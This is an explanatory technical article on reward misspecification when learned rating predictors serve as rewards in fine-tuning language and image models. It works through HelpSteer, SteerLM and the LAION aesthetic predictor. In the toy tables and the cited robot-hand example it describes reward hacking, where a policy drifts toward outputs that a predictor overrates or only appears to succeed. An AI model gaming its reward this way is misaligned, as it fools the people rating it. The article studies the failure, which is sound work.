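# Reward misspecification when a learned attribute predictor serves as the reward in fine-tuning

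## Ratings, predictors and rewards

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score that training raises and the result that the designers wanted. Generative AI is prone to it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a beautiful picture. Developers can instead ask people to rate a sample of outputs on a named quality, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the generative model until its outputs earn higher predictions. The reward is therefore a predicted rating, which can be wrong because people misjudge the output or because the second model mispredicts their rating.

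A text or image generator is first pretrained to imitate a very large collection of writing or pictures. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that then adapts the model to a particular purpose. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$, and the user sees one sample from that distribution. Researchers call the distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$.

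Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number $r(x,y)$ for each output. The model produces a batch of outputs, each output gets a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The updated model then produces the next batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this loop as what makes the method more than supervised training with a different formula, because the examples come from the model's current distribution, which changes during training.

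The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far it has moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is an average over outputs drawn from the fine-tuned policy $\pi$. Each output contributes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under $\pi$ than under the starting policy $\pi_0$. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If every output drawn from $\pi$ were ten times as likely as under $\pi_0$, the divergence would be $\log 10$, about 2.3.

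### Standard RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually gets its reward from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to short summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers first looked at pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The team then trained a reward model on those choices. This was a language model with an added output that returns a single number, fitted so that the preferred summary tends to get the higher number (the Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices). Last came reinforcement learning, with the reward model's number as the reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

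$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, which on average equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

Human judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the same steps to general instructions, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT.

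### The attribute predictor

A developer can also ask people to rate responses. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an NVIDIA dataset, raters scored each response to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), uses a scale from 0 to 4.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and three raters score one response 3, 4 and 3 for helpfulness. A model trained on many thousands of such prompts, responses and ratings will predict a rating, say 3.1, for a carpet answer that nobody has rated. This model is an attribute predictor. When developers use the 3.1 as the reward for producing that answer, the attribute predictor is serving as a reward model.

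Fine-tuning uses a predictor instead of the raters themselves mostly because it needs so many ratings so quickly. A modest hypothetical run of 500 updates with 512 outputs each produces 256,000 outputs. At a minute per rating, that is more than 4,000 hours of work, and raters would have to finish each batch before the next update could start. Stiennon and colleagues report that their own training set, part of a release of about 65,000 comparisons, took thousands of labeller hours. In InstructGPT, a typical case, Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

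### Rating error and prediction error

Three quantities are enough to locate what can go wrong. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, let $U$ be the intended value, the mark that the output deserves given what the designers were after. Let $H$ be the mark that people would give it if they saw it (the average over the pool of raters, where they differ). Let $R$ be the mark that the predictor returns. With all three on the same scale,

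$$R - U = (H - U) + (R - H).$$

The rating error $H - U$ and the prediction error $R - H$ sum to $R - U$, because $H$ cancels.

In a hypothetical example, a user pastes in a rental contract and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The answer is fluent and well organised but gets the notice period wrong, so it deserves a 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The predictor gives it a 4. If the raters don't open the contract, they also give it a 4, so the rating error is 3 and the prediction error is zero. If they check the clause, they give it a 1, so the rating error is zero and the prediction error is 3. The predictor may have made this error because its training data held few fluent answers with low marks.

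The reward is 4 in both cases, so this output pushes the policy in exactly the same direction. The difference shows up when somebody tries to find the fault. Fresh ratings from the careful team expose the predictor at once. Fresh ratings from the hasty team confirm it, and more data of the same kind would only teach the predictor to reproduce the mistake more faithfully. (The two errors can also cancel, when raters overvalue an output and the predictor happens to undershoot them.)

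Published work often combines the two errors. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write true utility as the learned reward plus a single error term. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) do separate the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human labellers with a large fixed reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This sets $H$ equal to $U$ by construction, so any failure in their experiments came from prediction error. They name the other error, the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend, as the study's main limitation. Their example is a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball.

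Both errors appear in the summarisation work. Labellers in an earlier project liked summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor, which is rating error if the researchers were right. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This agreement is only partly reassuring, because nobody can measure $U$ directly. The researchers' judgement had to serve as a proxy for it, and agreement could be just as high if labellers and researchers made the same mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, saying that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

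Stiennon and colleagues measured some of the prediction error in their own reward model. They had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### An accurate predictor as a training target

A predictor with small errors on test data can still be unsafe to train against, as a toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. For one prompt, the starting policy has three possible outputs. It produces a good one (acceptability 0.9) and a fair one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score for some irrelevant feature. The table uses one simple choice of spurious scores, 1 for the bad output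 and 0 for the other two, which gives rewards of 0.54 for the good output, 0.36 for the fair one and 0.64 for the bad one.

When training maximises reward $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\lambda)$. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the penalty, so training optimises the reward more strongly.

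| Penalty weight λ | Good output | Fair output | Bad output | Mean reward | Mean acceptability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

On samples from the starting policy this reward looks fine. It correlates with acceptability at about 0.82, and it ranks the two common outputs correctly every time. But a test score is an average weighted by how often each output occurs in the test, and training changes those weights. The bad output hardly counts in the test and makes up most of what the last policy produces. Liu and colleagues put the general point in terms of distributions: good predictive performance on the outputs that people labelled does not guarantee good behaviour on the outputs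 that the optimised policy goes on to produce. (Why optimisation should seek out the errors so reliably is a question about the statistics of selection.)

The table also helps separate three terms that the literature often blurs. Misspecification is a property of the reward, so it is the same in every row and exists even if no policy is trained on it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it as a failure to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. This definition excludes errors that leave the ranking unchanged. For example, a predictor that scores every output half a point too high is always wrong but harmless, because only the differences between outputs for the same prompt steer the policy.

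Reward hacking is a behaviour, whereas overoptimisation is a stage of training. In this case, the hacking is the growing share of the bad output, which the policy produces more often because it scores well on something irrelevant. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. In the table, that regime begins somewhere between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, but hacking begins earlier. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the bad output's share has already more than quadrupled, yet the policy is better on average than the one it started from, so a developer who watched only the average would not notice the hacking.

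The same can happen in real training runs. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies more and more strongly against an early reward model, labellers at first liked the summaries better. Then their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates, and find that some reward errors are harmless and some even help. For example, it can help to score a mediocre output too low if the policy already produces it often, because training can otherwise stall around such outputs for a very long time. They also prove that a wrong score barely matters if the starting policy produces the output rarely enough, but the threshold for how rare it must be shrinks exponentially with the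 length of training. This is consistent with the table, which shows where optimisation ends up if it runs to completion, however long that takes.

A more accurate reward model also does not always produce a better policy. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), one reward model ranked every output correctly but gave them all nearly the same score. Policies trained against it did worse than policies trained against less accurate models, because a nearly flat reward provides little signal for updates. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares eight strong ones, all roughly matched to the policy being trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained against them with reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy was trained against the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.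 The differences between the policies may well be noise, in which case a 13-point range in benchmark scores made no measurable difference to the trained policy.

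## Training a model to predict human ratings

What an attribute predictor learns depends first on the raters' instructions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2* define helpfulness as an overall quality rating. Raters give a 4 to a response that completely fits the spirit of the request, a 2 to one that helps in part but misses the overall goal, and a 0 to one that misses the point. Correctness includes both factual accuracy and completeness. Verbosity is rated relative to what the user would expect, so two responses of the same length can get different verbosity ratings.

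The guidelines include worked examples for cases the definitions leave open. In one, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets a 3. In another, a long list of eczema treatments breaks off in the middle of a drug's name and still gets a 3 for helpfulness and a 4 for coherence. Other people might well score both cases differently. Raters who follow the examples will agree with one another, but partly because they are applying the taste of whoever wrote the guidelines.

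Raters could also mark a correctness score as uncertain, for instance because they couldn't verify a key fact. The predictor learns five scores, and none of them includes this uncertainty. In the earlier rental contract example, a 4 from a rater who never opened the document would look the same in the training data as a 4 from a rater who had checked the clause.

The NVIDIA team hired about 1,000 U.S.-based raters through the annotation company Scale AI. The team didn't expect them to know other languages or programming, so it removed prompts that weren't in English or that contained code. A developer who later uses the predictor to score code is relying on it to generalize from ratings of other kinds of answers.

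### How far raters agree

At least three raters marked each response, and each rater marked both responses to a prompt in turn, which helped keep the marks consistent. If the helpfulness marks for a response were more than 2 points apart, two more raters marked it. Each response had 3.41 raters on average. If every response had either three or five raters, about 20% needed the extra two.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, in a version that weights disagreements by their square:

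$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared gap between two raters' marks for the same response, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average you would expect if you shuffled each rater's marks across responses. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Squaring makes a 4-point gap count sixteen times as much as a 1-point gap. The correction for chance matters because two raters who give nearly everything a 4 will usually agree even if neither reads the responses.

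| Attribute | First annotations | After improvements | After final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Squared disagreement about helpfulness started at more than half the level that shuffled ratings would give, and fell to 29% of that level by the second column.

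It would be easy to conclude from the low figures for coherence that raters argued about it more than about helpfulness. They probably didn't. For two raters with the same average and spread, $D_{\text{chance}}$ is twice the variance of the marks. The published standard deviations are 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, which makes $D_{\text{chance}}$ about 3.2 and 0.84. The final kappas then imply an actual squared gap of roughly 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.48 for coherence. (The exact numbers depend on how the published scores combine the raters' marks, but coherence doesn't come out worse on either reading.)

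Coherence ratings vary little. They average 3.64 out of 4, so a model that predicted 3.64 for every response would have a typical error of only 0.65 points. A predictor trained on such data can have a low test error even though very few of its training examples were incoherent.

### What the filtering removed

Some of the rise in kappa came from better instructions. The team clarified edge cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns into account and how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. The rest came from discarding marks. For responses with up to five raters, the team kept only the three marks that agreed most closely. It also discarded all marks from raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, it dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness marks were still more than 2 points apart. Across all stages, the team removed about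 half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

Clarifying an edge case can correct a misunderstanding. Keeping the marks that agree raises kappa whether or not the discarded marks were mistakes.

Suppose that 60% of the rater pool would give a blunt answer a 4 for helpfulness and the other 40% would give it a 1, for an average of 2.8. The first three raters give 4, 4 and 1, so two more rate it. If those two split, the three closest marks are 4, 4 and 4. If both give a 1, the three closest are 1, 1 and 1. In either case the data show perfect agreement on a label more than a point away from the true average, so the last filter removes nothing. Over many responses with this 60/40 split, the label would be 4 in 68% of cases, which would raise the average label from 2.8 to 3.05.

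The team set the final threshold at 2 points partly because raters can differ through individual preference as well as misunderstanding. Removing whole raters for low agreement seems riskier for those who consistently apply an unusual standard, since they can get the same low agreement score as careless raters.

Some evidence suggests that the cleaner data produced a better predictor. A Llama 3 70B model trained on *HelpSteer2* picked the better of two responses 88.8% of the time on the original RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on *HelpSteer*, which had one rater per response. But *HelpSteer2* also has different prompts, its responses come from stronger models, and the team searched for the attribute weights that gave the best benchmark result. The benchmark also has only one designated winner per item, so it doesn't penalize a predictor for erasing real disagreement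 between raters.

### From marks to a predictor

NVIDIA's earlier design was a language model that writes its ratings out as text. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained it on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. They rescaled each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and joined seven of them into a string that begins, for example, `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`. The model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and learns to continue with the string $v$, by minimising

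$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)}\left[\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})\right].$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model. Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct next piece of the string, $v_t$, given the prompt, the response and the earlier pieces. To label a new response, the model writes the most probable piece at each step. Each digit therefore depends on the digits before it, so a mistaken quality score can make the helpfulness score wrong too.

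The loss also doesn't account for the distance between digits. If the right answer is 6, it penalizes probability placed on 7 exactly as much as probability placed on 0. This may be one reason why *HelpSteer* found that a regression model, which outputs numbers directly, worked better.

*HelpSteer2* also uses regression. A language model reads the prompt and response, and a linear layer turns the model's vector of internal values at the end of the response into five weighted sums, one for each attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between these sums and the human ratings.

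Squared error leads to the mean rating. Suppose the model returns a number $c$ for some response, and the mark $h$ varies from rater to rater. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-c)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(h) + (\mathbb{E}[h]-c)^2.$$

The model can't change how much the raters differ, so the best value of $c$ is the mean of their marks. The result is the same whether the developer averages the three marks before training or trains on them one at a time.

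The raters split over the blunt answer, with 60% giving it a 4 and 40% giving it a 1. An ideal regression model trained on the unfiltered ratings would predict the mean, 2.8, which no rater gave. It would predict the same score for a response that everyone found slightly less than good, so the disagreement is lost in training. An ideal model trained with SteerLM's loss would learn the split, giving 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 1, but would lose it when writing the label, because it would output 4, the more likely digit.

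### The LAION aesthetic predictor

For images, the best-known predictor comes from LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes models trained to predict how much people like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. They don't work on the image directly. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, first converts it into a vector called an embedding, $e(y)$. The predictor is then a weighted sum:

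$$r(y) = w \cdot e(y) + b$$

The formula doesn't include the prompt, so an attractive image gets the same score whether or not it shows what the prompt asked for. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a public port of the predictor, has five layers but comments out the nonlinear functions that would normally separate them, which makes the five layers equivalent to one.

Schuhmann's team had also tried nonlinear networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. The team still chose the linear model because they thought its rankings of web images looked better. The choice therefore rested on a few developers' judgment rather than on accuracy in predicting the ratings, though this may have been sensible because the rated images differ from the web images the team wanted to rank.

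Papers that use the predictor give different sizes for its training set. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gives 176,000 ratings and doesn't name a version. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives over 400,000 for Version 2 and says that Black and colleagues also used Version 2. Schuhmann's account mostly explains the difference. Version 1 had only 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. Version 2 had 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, or about 441,000 items.

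The figure of 176,000 therefore matches one part of Version 2 and rules out Version 1. Kevin Black is an author of both papers, which makes the later statement more credible. Hugging Face also hosts a public weights file for DDPO, the method that Black and colleagues introduced. That file, *ddpo-aesthetic-predictor / aesthetic-model.pth*, originally had a name that listed all three sources of Version 2. Both papers almost certainly used Version 2, and the smaller number leaves out the logos and photographs.

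More than half of the items are photographs from a single website, rated by a separate group of people. The predictor fits one set of weights to all three sources, as if a 6 for a photograph meant the same as a 6 for an AI-generated picture.

LAION built the predictor to select training images. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on images with a predicted score of 5 or higher. Uehara and colleagues later fine-tuned version 1.5 with the same predictor as the reward. Any fault in the predictor could affect the model twice, through the choice of training images and through the reward.

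### Two attributes with nearly one signal

Two of the five attributes in *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness and correctness, give largely the same information about a response. Their correlation is 0.943, and squaring it shows that a straight-line prediction of one from the other explains 89% of the variance. Someone who knew only a response's correctness score could predict its helpfulness score with a typical error of about 0.42 points.

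The older dataset shows the same overlap less obviously. *HelpSteer* reported that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and took this as evidence that they comprehensively capture what makes a response helpful. But the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.8525, so correctness alone explains 72.7%. The other three attributes together add about 0.3 percentage points.

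*HelpSteer2* attributes the even higher figure in its data to strong models nearly always writing coherently, which leaves factual accuracy as the main difference between good and bad responses. This is plausible, but the rating form could also have contributed. Its definition of correctness includes covering everything the prompt asked for, which is a large part of being helpful. The same person also rates both attributes, so their overall impression of the response may influence both ratings. Having different people rate the two attributes would help to separate these explanations.

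Because the correctness and helpfulness ratings overlap, a high correctness score is only weak evidence that a high helpfulness score is right. If a response misleads the raters about a fact, they will probably rate it higher on both attributes, and a reward that adds the two scores counts the same mistake twice. The data also contain few responses that score high on one attribute and low on the other, such as an accurate answer to a question the user didn't ask. A predictor could fit most of the data by returning nearly the same number for both attributes, and the few cases where that fails would barely raise the test error.

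By contrast, verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 in *HelpSteer* to 0.06 in *HelpSteer2*, so verbosity ratings in the newer data carry information separate from helpfulness.

### Can predicted labels beat human labels?

SteerLM fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with their ratings, so that a user can later request responses with particular ratings. Dong and colleagues used their predictor to label these responses, including the Open Assistant ones that already had human ratings. They argue that this improves the labels because some raters misread the instructions, lack the expertise or are stricter than others, and a predictor trained on all their ratings should smooth out such differences.

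In the notation of the previous section, write rater $j$'s mark for an output as

$$h_j = U + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

$U$ is the intended value. The bias $b$ is the rating error $H - U$, which is the part of the error that the whole pool shares. The noise $\varepsilon_j$ is rater $j$'s own deviation and averages zero over the pool. Averaging the marks of $m$ independent raters divides the variance of the noise by $m$. A predictor can also reduce this variance, because it pools marks from many similar responses, but neither method changes $b$.

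A predicted label can be closer to the rater pool's average than a human rating is, but this is less likely the more raters the human rating averages over. In the filtered *HelpSteer2* data, the final kappa implies that one rater's helpfulness rating is typically about 0.6 points from the pool's average, and the mean of three raters about 0.35. A predictor with a typical error of 0.5 points would be more accurate than one rater but less accurate than the mean of three.

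Dong and colleagues tested their claim in an ablation, an experiment that adds the parts of a method one at a time. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 prompts and scored each answer from 1 to 10. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the totals are averages over the two.

| Version of the model | Its score | ChatGPT 3.5's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
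| No attribute labels | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7% |
| Human labels | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2% |
| Human labels, plus training on the 3,400 top-rated samples | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1% |
| Predicted labels | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7% |

Switching from human to predicted labels raises the model's score relative to ChatGPT's by 4.6 percentage points, but only about half of this comes from a higher score for the model itself. The rest comes from a lower score for ChatGPT, which can happen even if ChatGPT's answers stay the same, because GPT-4 saw both answers together and may have marked one down when the other improved. The model's own score rose by 0.19 points per prompt on the ten-point scale. The paper's 0.2% margin covers repeated grading of identical answers, but not the variation from retraining the model or choosing another 80 prompts.

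GPT-4 is also a questionable judge for this claim. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour longer answers with more varied vocabulary, and their finished model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Rankings by twelve human volunteers implied that the finished model had a 59% chance of beating ChatGPT, while GPT-4's scores implied 66%. This suggests that GPT-4's bias didn't create the whole advantage. However, the volunteers never compared a model trained on human labels with one trained on predicted labels, so the evidence for denoising comes from GPT-4 alone.

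Even if the gain is real, the predicted labels may not have been closer to the truth. They depend only on the text of the prompt and response, so a model can learn from them more easily than from human ratings, which also vary with the rater. This would be true even if the labels were consistently wrong. For example, if the Open Assistant raters overvalued long answers, the predicted labels would have had the same bias with less noise, and GPT-4 would probably have scored a model trained on them as an improvement.

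A more direct test would compare both the raw marks and the predicted labels with new ratings of the same responses. Raters from the original pool could show whether the predictor had removed noise, but testing whether it had also removed bias would require raters who don't share that pool's biases.

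## How predicted ratings are used in fine-tuning

A developer can use predicted ratings in four main ways: to label training examples, to pick the best of several outputs, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, or to update the generator by backpropagating the predictor's gradient into it. The same prediction errors can do very different amounts of harm in each. The harm depends largely on how far training can raise the probability of an overrated output, and on whether training keeps producing new outputs that the predictor misrates.

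### Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning

SteerLM starts by training the predictor and using it to label a large set of existing responses. It then swaps the roles of ratings and text. A language model reads the prompt $x$ and the string of ratings $v$, and learns to write the response $y$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)}\left[\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The model is trained with the ordinary loss for imitating text, with the ratings added to the input. Bad responses are useful too, because the model learns from them what low ratings mean. When the model is in use, Dong and colleagues set the ratings for quality and helpfulness to 9 and those for all other attributes to 0.

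The training data combined 48,800 Open Assistant conversations with 348,600 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that has no attribute ratings. The predictor's labels were therefore the only ones available for nearly 88% of the conversations. Adding HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity raised the model's score relative to ChatGPT's from 102.7% to 103.7%. But the ratio rose only because ChatGPT's score from GPT-4 fell by more than the model's own, which dropped from 649.75 to 646.00.

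If one in ten responses to a prompt carries the top label, a model that had learned perfectly would, when asked for that label, write each of those responses ten times as often as before and never write the others. In general, the factor is $1/P(v \mid x)$, where $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of responses to prompt $x$ that carry the requested label $v$. A response that the predictor wrongly gave the top label gains by the same factor as a correctly labeled one, and no more, however much the predictor overrated it. The predictor doesn't rate the new model's responses at this stage, so training can't move the model towards new errors by the predictor.

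The weakness of the method is that a request may have little effect. Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations from the most harmful category of a red-teaming dataset, in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour from a model, and had SteerLM answer the opening messages at four toxicity settings. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The mean score was 0.063 at a requested toxicity of 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. Raising the setting did increase toxicity, but only by 0.04 across the full range, and more than half of that increase came between 0 and 3. Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour setting of 9 but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or lower.

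### Requests that the data rarely contain

One possible reason for the small effect is that the request itself was unusual. If the other attributes kept their default values, the highest setting asked for a response with top quality, top helpfulness and top toxicity. Raters seldom give that combination. (The model may also have seen few very toxic responses of any kind, which would have the same effect.)

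Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, far more than the data can cover. The loss only constrains the model on combinations that appear in the data. For any other request, the model must extrapolate from what it learned about each digit separately, and it may follow one digit and ignore another. The user gets no warning, since the model accepts every string.

Requesting an extreme rating can make responses worse for reasons other than the rating's rarity. *HelpSteer* requested 4 out of 4 for complexity and verbosity, but *HelpSteer2* found that requesting 2 for both gave better responses with the newer data. Rarity doesn't explain this change well, because a 4 is about as unusual in both datasets. For verbosity, it is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in the new data and 2.7 in the old, and complexity is similar. The explanation in *HelpSteer2* fits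 better. Responses in the new data are around three times as long, so a high setting now corresponds to a response much longer than people want.

### Training on the model's own samples

SteerLM's last step is meant to avoid rare combinations of attribute ratings. Dong and colleagues listed every combination in the annotated data, kept those with a quality of 9, and sampled from them at random. They had the model write several responses to each training prompt, requesting the sampled ratings each time. After the predictor rated these responses, they used them for a second round of attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, with the predicted ratings as labels instead of the requested ones.

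Relabelling is sensible, since a response requested at quality 9 may not be that good. But it makes training depend on the predictor again, which the earlier stage mostly avoids. The responses now come from the model, no person has rated them, and they can differ from anything in the predictor's training data. If the model writes a fluent wrong answer and the predictor gives it a 9, the second round trains the model to produce similar answers when asked for quality 9. Standard RLHF has the same loop but repeats it many more times.

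Dong and colleagues ran the loop once. The model's score rose from 646.00 to 655.75, a gain of 0.12 points per prompt, and the ratio of its score to ChatGPT's rose by half a percentage point. GPT-4 is again the only judge, so the gain doesn't show whether the model learned to give better answers in the second round or answers that GPT-4 and the predictor both overrate.

### SteerLM 2.0

According to *HelpSteer2*, the original SteerLM does nothing to enforce the attributes that a user requests. Its replacement, SteerLM 2.0, works out what the model's distribution ought to be and trains towards it. Write $a$ for the requested ratings. Bayes' rule gives

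$$P(y \mid a,x) \propto P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x).$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the response, and $P(a \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the response has the requested ratings. Suppose the ordinary model is equally likely to write two responses, and the predictor gives the first a 60% chance of having the requested ratings and the second a 15% chance. The target then makes the first response four times as likely as the second.

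The predictor returns a single number for each attribute, which the team had to convert into probabilities. It divided each predicted rating by 4 to get a value $r$ between 0 and 1, then spread the probability around $r$ with a beta distribution (a bell-like curve confined to that interval) with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. The team chose 24 to match the spread in the training data. For a predicted rating of 3.1, the standard deviation is about a third of a point, even if the response is unlike anything the raters saw, when the prediction is surely less reliable.

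For training, the SteerLM model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response $y_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)},$$

where $Q'$ is the model that wrote it. Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for the fact that some responses turn up more often than the target says they should. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1 and compared with the shares that the current model gives to the same ten responses. At the start each share is a tenth, so an update makes a response with a weight of 0.3 more likely and one with a weight of 0.02 less likely. The team did this twice, using the improved model to write the second set of responses.

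On MT-Bench, a set of multi-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the score rose from 8.17 for the original method to 8.24 and then 8.28. Scores did not improve on the other two benchmarks, Arena Hard (39.3 to 39.1) and AlpacaEval (31.1 to 29.9). The team also used MT-Bench to help choose which saved version of a model to keep, so a gain there is less surprising than it would be on the other two. All three benchmarks measure general quality, and repeating the toxicity test would give more evidence on whether SteerLM 2.0 is better at following requests.

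### Best-of-n sampling, then training on the winners

A simpler approach is to draw $n$ outputs for each prompt, keep the one with the highest predicted rating, and fine-tune the model on the outputs kept. Meta did this as part of fine-tuning Llama 2.

It is possible to calculate how far the selection moves the distribution. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single random output, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and this is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at that rank. With $n = 4$, outputs near the top become four times as likely and the median output half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

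$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 4$ this is $1.386 - 0.75$, or about 0.64. For $n = 16$ it is 1.84.

Many papers, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The formula's derivation assumes the $n$ outputs are all different, and repeats reduce the divergence. In their toy example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The best of four is the better output 15 times out of 16, and the divergence is 0.46 instead of the 0.64 given by the formula. As $n$ grows, the formula increases without limit, while the true divergence in this example never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. For long texts, where any particular output is very improbable,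 the formula is nearly exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method, which also covers continuous outputs such as images.

Selection uses only the ranking. A predictor that overrates an output by three points does no more harm than one that overrates it just enough to win. But repeated rounds multiply. If a model perfectly learns to imitate the best of four, then the best of four of its outputs is the best of sixteen of the original's, and a third round makes it the best of sixty-four. The toy example from the first section, in which the predictor gives its highest score to a bad output that the starting policy produces 2% of the time, shows what this does:

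| Rounds of best-of-4 | Good output | Fair output | Bad output | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| One | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Two | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 0.76 |
| Three | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% | 0.54 |

One round of fine-tuning is worth doing here, but three rounds leave the policy much worse than it was at the start. The percentages are only approximate, because a real model won't imitate the winners perfectly.

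### Policy gradient methods

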